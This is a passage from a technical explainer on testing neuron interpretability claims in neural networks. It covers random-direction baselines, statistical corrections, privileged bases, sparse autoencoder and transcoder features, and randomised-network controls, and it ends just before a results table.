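A researcher who wants to test a particular neuron has to choose how to draw the directions. The simplest method gives every direction the same chance. Draw one number for each neuron from a standard bell curve, and divide the list by its length:

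v = z / ‖z‖, with each zᵢ drawn from N(0, 1)

These uniform draws ignore the fact that, in most layers, activation vectors vary far more along some directions than others. A comment on *feature targeted llc estimation distinguishes sae features* calls random directions a weak baseline for this reason, and suggests using mixtures of learned features or directions towards other activation vectors instead. The early write-up on Pythia provides some evidence that this variation matters. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the 30 or so directions along which activations varied most tended to be highly interpretable, while the remaining directions found by the same method were not noticeably more interpretable than neurons.

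Draws that match the data's covariance take account of this. The covariance matrix records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. A researcher doesn't need to compute it. It is enough to take a large sample of activation vectors xₖ, subtract their average x̄, multiply each by its own random number zₖ and add them up:

v = w / ‖w‖, with w = z₁(x₁ − x̄) + z₂(x₂ − x̄) + z₃(x₃ − x̄) + …

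This makes a considerable difference in the layer with ten classes, where most of the variation comes from differences between classes, so matched draws lean towards the class averages. Along a matched direction, the class averages have a spread of about 9, compared with 3 along a uniformly drawn one, while the noise remains 1. The top examples become even purer, so a neuron has to do better to stand out.

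The choice of baseline can change a finding. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* describes experiments that push the model's activations along a direction and measure how much its next-token predictions change. Two earlier studies had used directions drawn uniformly at random as their baseline, and against that baseline the errors sparse autoencoders make when they reconstruct an activation vector seemed to change the predictions abnormally. With an improved baseline, which Lee (2024) calls the "cov-random mixture", the errors no longer looked abnormal.

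Matched draws partly reflect what the network has learned, because training shapes the covariance used to draw them. If training has put a concept along a direction of large variation, many matched draws will point partly towards it, and a neuron that encodes the concept will have trouble beating them. It is therefore best to compare the neuron with both uniform and matched draws. A neuron that beats only the uniform draws lies along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, and other such directions would do as well.

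### What to score

The random directions should go through the same procedure as the neuron. This is simple when the claim names its concept in advance, as in "N responds to threats". The researcher labels the threats in a sample of text once, then calculates the F1 score or the correlation for N and for every random direction. If the activation vectors are already on disk, each additional direction requires only one dot product per token.

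A ReLU neuron may be zero on 98 per cent of tokens, while the value along a random direction is seldom exactly zero and may be positive on half of them. Counting every positive value as "active" would therefore give the random direction an unfairly low precision. Bau and colleagues avoided this by setting each unit's threshold at the top 0.5 per cent of its values. For a neuron that is active on 2 per cent of tokens, the corresponding threshold is the top 2 per cent of values along each random direction. The learned features in the early write-up on Pythia subtract a constant and pass the result through a ReLU, which removes small values. To test whether this alone made the features easier to describe, the write-up applied a comparable treatment to random directions and found no noticeable improvement in the score on mixed fragments.

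If a language model wrote N's description after reading N's top examples, scoring random directions on that description would favour N, because the description was written for N. For a fair comparison, each random direction needs a description based on its own top examples. The comparison then shows whether N is easier to describe than a random direction, but not whether N responds more to threats.

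The direction's sign also matters. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, and the top examples of one are the bottom examples of the other. A researcher who examines only N's high values should examine only the high values of each random direction. If the researcher tried both ends of N and kept the better one, they should do the same for each random direction.

### How many draws

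Suppose a researcher draws n random directions, and r of them score at least as high as the neuron. The p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

If N's F1 score for threats is 0.27, and 12 out of 999 random directions reach 0.27 or more, then p = 13/1,000, or 1.3 per cent. The formula adds 1 to both counts because N is ranked along with the random directions. If N were just another random direction, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so its chance of coming 13th or higher would be 13 in 1,000. With n draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 5 per cent takes at least 19 draws.

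This p-value is valid if the researcher chose N before looking at the scores, but usually the researcher has searched a whole layer and picked the best neuron for threats. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer of this kind. At a threshold of 5 per cent, about 154 would pass even if none were better than random directions. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of neurons examined. For 3,072 neurons, N's p-value must be at most 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016. Since the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), the researcher needs at least 61,439 random directions.

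| Neurons examined | Threshold for each | Fewest random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| 3,072 | 0.0016% | 61,439 |

With the minimum number of draws, N passes only if it scores higher than every random direction, so it is sensible to use several times as many. This takes little computation for a labelled concept, but it is hardly practical when a language model has to write and score a description for each direction. In that case, the researcher can choose a few promising neurons on one half of the data and test only those on the other half. With ten candidates, 199 draws are enough.

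Another way is to repeat the whole search with random directions. The researcher draws 3,072 random directions, keeps the highest score, and does this 19 times. If the layer's best neuron beats all 19 scores, its p-value is 5 per cent, with no further correction. This takes 58,368 directions, nearly as many as the Bonferroni method. Random rotations like those of Bau and colleagues are a convenient source, because each one supplies as many directions as the layer has neurons. They also suit claims about the layer as a whole, such as "this layer has more neurons that match a concept than chance would produce". For these claims, the researcher counts matches instead of keeping the highest score, and 19 rotations are enough for a test at 5 per cent.

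For finding a list of neurons rather than a single one, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, because it is designed to avoid even one false entry. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false entries. It sorts the p-values of m neurons from lowest to highest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05·k/m, and accepts all neurons up to that position. If 300 of 3,072 neurons beat every random draw, a p-value of 0.0049 is low enough to accept them, and 204 draws are enough to reach it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) counts the lack of a stated threshold, which a rule like this one supplies, among the reasons why interpretability researchers largely stopped reading lists of neurons.

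A low p-value does not show that the difference is large. If the random directions all have F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.26, a neuron with a score of 0.27 beats all of them but still detects threats poorly. The neuron's score should therefore appear next to the p-value, along with the median and highest scores of the random directions.

A high p-value is consistent with the claim that N responds to threats. If every direction in the layer separates threats from other messages to some extent, N does too, and its average activation is still higher on threats. But the researcher loses the reason for singling out N, since an alarm built on a random direction would probably work about as well.

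## Choosing between a network's own neurons and other directions

Neurons did better than random directions in AlexNet but not in BERT or Pythia. Much of this difference may come from where in each network the researchers looked, because the architecture makes the neuron axes different from all other directions only at some points.

### How an activation function makes axes special

A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), erasing the second coordinate. But if we first rotate the vector anticlockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again.

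Without an activation function, the rotation would make no difference. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider a network that only multiplies its input x by two matrices, first W₁ and then W₂. If we multiply W₁ by a rotation O and let W₂ begin by undoing it, the two changes cancel out:

W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The neurons between the two matrices now have different values, but the output is the same for every input, so a single neuron there could represent anything.

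Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes to a ReLU layer's input have an equivalent change to its output. The only ones are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. These changes always map neuron axes onto neuron axes, and they preserve no other finite set of axes. Axes that the architecture or training sets apart in this way are privileged axes, which most papers call a "privileged basis".

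Both groups checked whether trained networks depend on these axes. Godfrey and colleagues changed one layer of a small image classifier just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much more after a random rotation than after a random reordering and rescaling of the layer's neurons. Brown and colleagues rotated and froze the layers one after another, retraining the later layers each time. The error rose about as much as when they replaced the frozen layers with untrained ones.

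The neurons' axes therefore matter to how the network computes, but they don't have to match concepts people can name, since superposition can cause concepts to be represented along other directions.

### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

A transformer has privileged axes in some places but not in others. Each layer includes an MLP, a small network that multiplies its input by one matrix to produce a long list of neurons, applies an activation function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. These neurons form privileged axes because the activation function acts on each one separately. The layer then adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates, so the axes are not privileged.

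Suppose that one layer adds W_out·h to the stream, where h is the list of its neurons' activations, and a later layer reads the stream through the matrix W_in. For any rotation R, we can replace W_out with R·W_out and W_in with W_in·Rᵀ. Since Rᵀ undoes R,

W_in·Rᵀ · R·W_out·h = W_in·W_out·h

If we do the same to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, all the stream's coordinates change and the network's calculations stay the same.

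Normalisation layers are a small exception. LayerNorm, the usual kind, subtracts the average of the coordinates and later multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. The average of (1, −1) is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. After the 45-degree turn, the average of (1.41, 0) is 0.71, and subtracting it leaves (0.71, −0.71), a shorter vector. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced LayerNorm with a version that rescales the vector using only its length, which rotation doesn't change. A language model with 200 million parameters trained just as well with it. Rotating the trained model's residual stream changed its loss of about 3.02 by less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

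In theory, then, the coordinates of the residual stream should be no different from random directions. But Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had found that a few of them reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates among the 1,280 in a typical layer of their own model. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which shows how much a few extreme values dominate a list:

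kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − x̄)²)²

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the coordinates of one token's vector, and x̄ is their average. If concepts lie along random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector that lies entirely along one of 1,280 axes has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated them.

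The outliers were just as strong without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm was not the cause. Elhage and colleagues also ruled out rounding errors by training models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the coordinates of their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The most likely remaining cause was the optimiser, Adam.

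Adam divides the update for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. In the first step, every weight therefore moves by the same amount. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, ordinary gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1), while Adam's is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but this now points along (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Rotating the coordinates therefore changes the direction in which Adam moves the weights, but doesn't affect gradient descent.

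Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with gradient descent. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve with Adam, but stayed level with the bell curve with gradient descent. Training with Adam took about a sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss. The model is tiny, but only the optimiser differed, so the comparison is good evidence that Adam can produce the outliers.

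*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) adds that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam, but a general rotation does. In a matrix-fitting experiment, such a rotation changed Adam's result by about a third of its size. Across twelve problems, rotation did not make the results systematically better or worse, so Adam can favour certain axes without any benefit to the network. Unusually large values in one coordinate of the residual stream are therefore weak evidence that the coordinate encodes a concept.

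### The rotation test without activation functions

If activation functions cause concepts to align with neurons, removing them should also remove the neurons' advantage over rotated directions. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with Network Dissection, the method that had found far fewer concepts in AlexNet after a rotation. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and ConvNeXt, a newer network that also lacks an activation function there.

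| Network | Activation function at the end of the block | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | more |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions of ResNet-50, because ConvNeXt differs from both in other ways. This comparison supports the explanation, which would also account for the difference between AlexNet's ReLU layer and Pythia's residual stream.

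Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept, whichever axes the researchers used. The ReLU therefore seems to do more than align existing concepts with individual neurons. But the networks might still represent the missing concepts across several directions, and Network Dissection doesn't detect such representations.

### Neurons in compact circuits

For language models, the main alternative to neurons has been the features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Researchers turned to these features because their descriptions scored higher than descriptions of neurons on automated tests. Two papers from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

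Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared how many neurons and how many learned features it takes to explain one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct and "has" is not. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the top contributors, and set all the others to their average values. The neurons they kept form a circuit. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, then

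faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. The researchers also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit's activations with their averages and checking that the preference disappeared.

Neurons got a poor reputation in this kind of work partly because earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons", although the second matrix has already mixed the real neurons there. Arora and colleagues used the neurons between the two matrices, where the axes are privileged, and needed about a hundredth as many neurons as output coordinates. With a better way of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, matching learned features.

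A small circuit shows that a network uses few neurons for one task, but those neurons may do other things in other tasks. In a second study, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons for this example and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". That leaves 234 others, so a compact circuit can still be hard for a person to read.

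### Learned features that copy neurons

Many learned features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each neuron, like each transcoder feature, has an input direction and an output direction. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

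In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, with 1 billion parameters, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary but 57.9 per cent of all feature activations. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 per cent. Early layers had few neuron features. The share of activations also depends heavily on the transcoder. In a series that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13 to 25 per cent of activations, so they do not make up the majority in every transcoder.

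A neuron feature doesn't respond to everything its neuron responds to. In one layer, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. This fits another of the paper's results, from an automated test of how well examples of one neuron's or feature's activity can be told apart from examples of others' activity. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activity range, but noticeably worse when they came from across the range. A transcoder may therefore keep the part of a neuron's range that is easiest to describe and drop much of the rest.

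Weaker activations still affect the network's predictions, which changed considerably when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in Gemma 3 4B. After they trained a single matrix to correct the outputs, the predictions came closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, although the transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately. With that correction, the strongest activations therefore provide most of the information needed for the predictions.

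Transcoder features were also much better than neurons at finding specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is a perfect score. But in the text that activated each one most, the chosen transcoder features responded to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the chosen neurons in almost none. The neurons could still have a high AUC because AUC doesn't account for how rare each phrase is.

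### Why ordinary neurons can score near chance

*Sparse Transformer* seems to contradict these results. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but for each token a gate keeps only the eight with the highest activations. They compared it with ordinary "dense" models, which have no gate. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each model, then used each description in a detection test with ten passages that activated the neuron and ten that didn't.

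| Model | Neurons per MLP | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the gated model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the gated model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Gated | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the descriptions of the dense neurons helped very little. The choice of examples may explain part of the conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski. GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from the passages that activated the neuron most, but the test drew its active passages from the whole range of activations, with probability proportional to activation.

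In the earlier example, a neuron's top 20 texts account for 2 per cent of its total activation, and 9,980 weaker ones account for the rest. Each active passage in the test therefore has a 2 per cent chance of being one of the top 20. A description that fits only the top 20, and fits them perfectly, will be right about all ten inactive passages and wrong about nearly all the active ones, so its expected accuracy is 0.51. If a gate removes the 9,980 weak activations, only the top 20 texts still activate the neuron, and the same description has an accuracy of 1.

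A gate can therefore raise the score without making the neuron's strongest activations more coherent. Researchers could separate this effect from a real difference in what the neurons learned by also scoring the dense neurons on their strongest activations alone.

There is probably a real difference too. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the gated model's MLPs, which had 8,192. They recorded which of the original neurons were active when each dense neuron was. It took about 150 original neurons to account for 80 per cent of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined signals related to body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time. These would not form a single concept whichever examples were chosen, but the experiment deliberately gave the dense MLP only an eighth as many neurons as the MLP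 it imitated.

The models also differ in size and design. The dense models have five layers, at most 8,192 neurons per MLP, and plain ReLU activations. Gemma and Llama are far larger and use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of them after an activation function. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may help a model hold more concepts while using few neurons at a time. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated the design's effect in these comparisons. For now, scores from small ReLU models are a poor guide to the neurons of large gated models, and vice versa.

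### Whether a second training run finds the same units

A neuron or learned feature that reflects something the task requires should reappear when researchers retrain the network from a different random start. If it doesn't reappear, it may still be real in that network, but it is less likely to be a natural unit of the task.

Most neurons in language models don't recur across models trained from different random seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five such GPT-2 models, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as counterparts in the other models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons during training and found that more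 than 80 per cent were still universal at later stages.

Two results for image networks seem to conflict, but they use different baselines. Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of separately trained networks as well as possible and found that, except in the narrowest networks, the matches were worse than between two untrained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested whether one network's neuron axes are arbitrary rotations of another's, and found that the axes of separately trained networks line up better than chance. Both results can hold, because two networks can have neurons that are more alike than rotated directions would be, even though few neurons have close counterparts.

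Sparse autoencoders add a second source of variation, because several trained on the same network can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The resulting dictionaries of 131,000 features had just 30 per cent in common. Because the network was the same each time, the differences must come from the method.

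Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders and counted how many of the recurring features were neuron features.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring in a second run | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

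In the smallest dictionary, about 94 per cent of neuron features recurred (7,600 of 8,100), compared with about 9 per cent of the other features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features. These results are the best evidence so far that neurons are real units of these layers. But many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions during training, so their failure to recur may reflect how the transcoder learns more than what the network contains. With another type of transcoder, many features recurred without matching any neuron.

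Individual features can also fail to recur in a second autoencoder even when both sets of features span the same subspace. Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with four directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another with four at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each direction in the first set has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart in the second, although both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, conclude that unstable features often arise this way. They also found that stable features carry most of the information that the network's predictions depend on, while each unstable feature has little effect.

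### No canonical dictionary

A recurring feature could still belong to just one of many reasonable ways to divide up the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

To test whether dictionaries were complete, the researchers moved features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller one. Others improved the smaller dictionary when added to it, so it had been missing information. To test whether the features were indivisible, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Features from larger dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a large dictionary's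 direction for "red triangle" might be roughly the sum of the directions for "red" and "triangle".

A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its entries are less basic, and no size satisfies both requirements. This result covers only sparse autoencoders, so networks may still have canonical units that another method could identify. A claim such as "The network has a feature for red triangles" is true relative to a dictionary of a certain size, so anyone making it should name the dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

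### Which directions to examine

The architecture determines where to start:

| Part of the network | Are the neuron axes privileged? | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer after a ReLU | Yes | Neurons |
| Neurons inside a transformer's MLP | Yes | Neurons, then transcoder features |
| MLP output and residual stream | Not by the architecture, though Adam can produce outliers | Learned features, or a direction built for the concept |
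| Convolutional block without a final activation function | No | As for the residual stream |
| Word vectors | No | Differences between words, such as "man" and "woman" |

In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign corresponds to a different input direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore recommend treating the two signs as separate units. When comparing neurons with learned features, they also recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest activations for each token. A label based on these activations should state the threshold.

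Transcoder features are most useful in early layers, where few of them copy neurons, and for rare or very specific concepts such as a two-word phrase. A transcoder is also a better choice than a sparse autoencoder for recovering the steps of an MLP's calculation. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on their gated model, where they knew the output direction of every neuron. The transcoder's closest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true directions, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's.

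A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as threats, can find a direction for it in the residual stream by averaging the activation vectors of inputs that contain the concept and subtracting the average for inputs that don't. This doesn't require a learned dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. The researcher should train it at least twice with different seeds, and check that a feature appears each time before basing a claim on it.

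## Repeating the analysis on untrained and partly random systems

A feature that appears in two separately trained autoencoders may still reflect the text more than the network. The word "stop" enters a language model as the same vector every time, so even a network with random weights will respond to it consistently. To find out what training contributed, researchers replace something learned in the system with random numbers and repeat the analysis.

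### What each control tests

A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and its layers then transform these vectors. Researchers can randomise different parts of this process to answer different questions.

| What the researcher replaces | What remains | What the trained system's advantage over the control shows |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The text and the network's architecture | Training contributed something |
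| All the weights except the embeddings | Also the learned similarities between words | The trained layers contributed something |
| Each token's embedding, with new noise at every occurrence | The trained layers, but no information about the text | The score is above the level expected by chance |
| The entries of an autoencoder's dictionary | The trained network and its activations | Learning the dictionary contributed something |

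Suppose a researcher says that neuron N encodes threats because it responds to "kill", "murder" and "shoot". If all the weights are random, the three words have unrelated vectors, and few neurons will respond to all three and little else. If the embeddings are trained and the other weights are random, the three vectors are probably similar, so even a random layer may contain a neuron that responds to all three words. If N detects threats no better than this random neuron, N's response is no evidence that the layers before it learned anything about threats.

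Neuron 512 of a random network has no special relation to neuron 512 of the trained one. A researcher who found neuron N by searching a whole layer should therefore search the same layer of each random network and compare N with the best neuron found there.

### Descriptions that fit untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made these comparisons in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at various layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream has coordinates, and 32 entries were active per token.

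They randomised the networks in three ways. The first replaced every weight matrix with values drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The second kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions, but randomised all the other weights. The third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a further control, they fed the trained network noise instead of embeddings.

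Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The descriptions were scored mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised networks about equally well.

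The features themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, then

token entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is divided equally among "stop", "quit", "end" and "cease" has an entropy of 2. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties of the text. In the randomised networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which means that many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

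Such features are easy to describe, which probably explains much of the randomised networks' success. With a description like "the word 'stop'", the scoring model can identify exactly which tokens match. A feature for veiled threats could be far more useful to someone studying the network but score lower, because veiled threats are harder to recognise.

High entropy is not enough to show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high in the noise control, whose descriptions were nearly useless. Low entropy doesn't show that a feature is simple either. A feature active on "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of 0, but the network has to combine two words to produce it. Heap and colleagues call their analysis of entropy preliminary.

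Two earlier comparisons found a difference between trained and random networks. In one, according to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their description scores. This partly agrees with the Pythia results, where the randomised networks scored relatively low in the smallest models and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Dictionary size may have contributed to this narrowing. The dictionary for Pythia-70M has 32,768 entries, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the dictionary for the largest model has 262,144, enough to give every token its own entry.

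In the other comparison, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure about chess from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare in a way that matches their meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A fork also depends on the positions of several pieces, which can't be read from any single move in the game record. A random network is a more demanding control for concepts that can be identified from individual tokens than for concepts that require combining them.

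### Structure that comes from the text

One reply to these results is that the autoencoders worked correctly, because text has real structure, a random network preserves much of it, and the autoencoder finds it. A commenter on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the results and was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model, but attributed the results partly to the automated description method.

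Heap and colleagues show mathematically how a random layer can preserve structure. Suppose that each input vector is a sparse mixture of concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists the amounts, most of which are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Multiplying by W leaves the amounts in z unchanged and gives each concept a new direction, which is a column of WD. If W maps a concept's direction from (1, 0) to (0.5, −1.2), the concept will have the new direction every time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find it much as it could before.

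Activation functions complicate this, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs. One dataset consisted of sparse mixtures of known directions, and the other of noise with the same mean and standard deviation. Before the data passed through the network, autoencoders needed far fewer active entries to reconstruct the mixtures than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random network can produce sparse structure even from inputs that had none. Heap and colleagues leave open whether Pythia mainly creates sparse structure in this way or preserves structure already in its inputs.

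A description such as "responds to 'stop'" can be true of both the trained and the random network, but the control undermines the inference that training produced the response. In practice, a word list would probably work as well as a feature that a random network also has. A match with the random network doesn't show that the trained network doesn't use the feature, because its later layers may rely on a signal that was already present in the embeddings.

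### A synthetic layer with 3,200 known concepts

Nobody knows the true concept directions in a real network, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built an artificial layer of 100 dimensions with 3,200 known directions, drawn at random. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these directions in varying amounts. To favor the autoencoders, they matched the settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones.

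They tested four designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active entries. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU learns thresholds, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

When every concept was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the concepts, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any entry of the BatchTopK dictionary. In a more realistic version, the most common concepts occurred in about 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK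 recovered 43 per cent of the concepts, and the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

Differences in how often concepts occur can explain this gap between explained variance and recovery. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of concepts account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance without representing rare concepts at all. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder represents a particular rare concept, such as threats in ordinary messages.

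Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real concepts are correlated. But their synthetic layer is also unusually crowded, with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in size. If 20 concepts are present, each with strength 1, the dot product with an absent concept's direction has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent concepts will then have dot products above 1, so even someone who knew the true directions could not tell from dot products alone which concepts were present. Korznikov and colleagues later used a dictionary of 73,728 directions on a 2,304-dimensional layer of a real network. For random directions in those numbers, with 160 concepts present, the same calculation gives only about five. Nobody knows how many concepts the real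 layer holds, so the synthetic result shows that autoencoders can fail badly, but not how often they do.

Results from other artificial data are mixed. Chanin trained autoencoders on data with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. The average cosine similarity between dictionary entries and the true features they were paired with ranged from about 0.56 to 0.79 for trained autoencoders. On data from the same benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues obtained averages of 0.31 to 0.50 for the three designs that had failed before and 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, though they calculated the averages slightly differently. How well autoencoders recover the true features seems to depend heavily on the data, the design and the settings.

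### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly random.

An autoencoder's encoder determines which inputs activate an entry, and its decoder holds the entries' directions. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The frozen-encoder version fixes each entry's input weights at random, so training can change only the entry's direction and how strong an input must be to activate it.

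The table shows the results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active entries. For each random start, it uses the version that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main comparisons.

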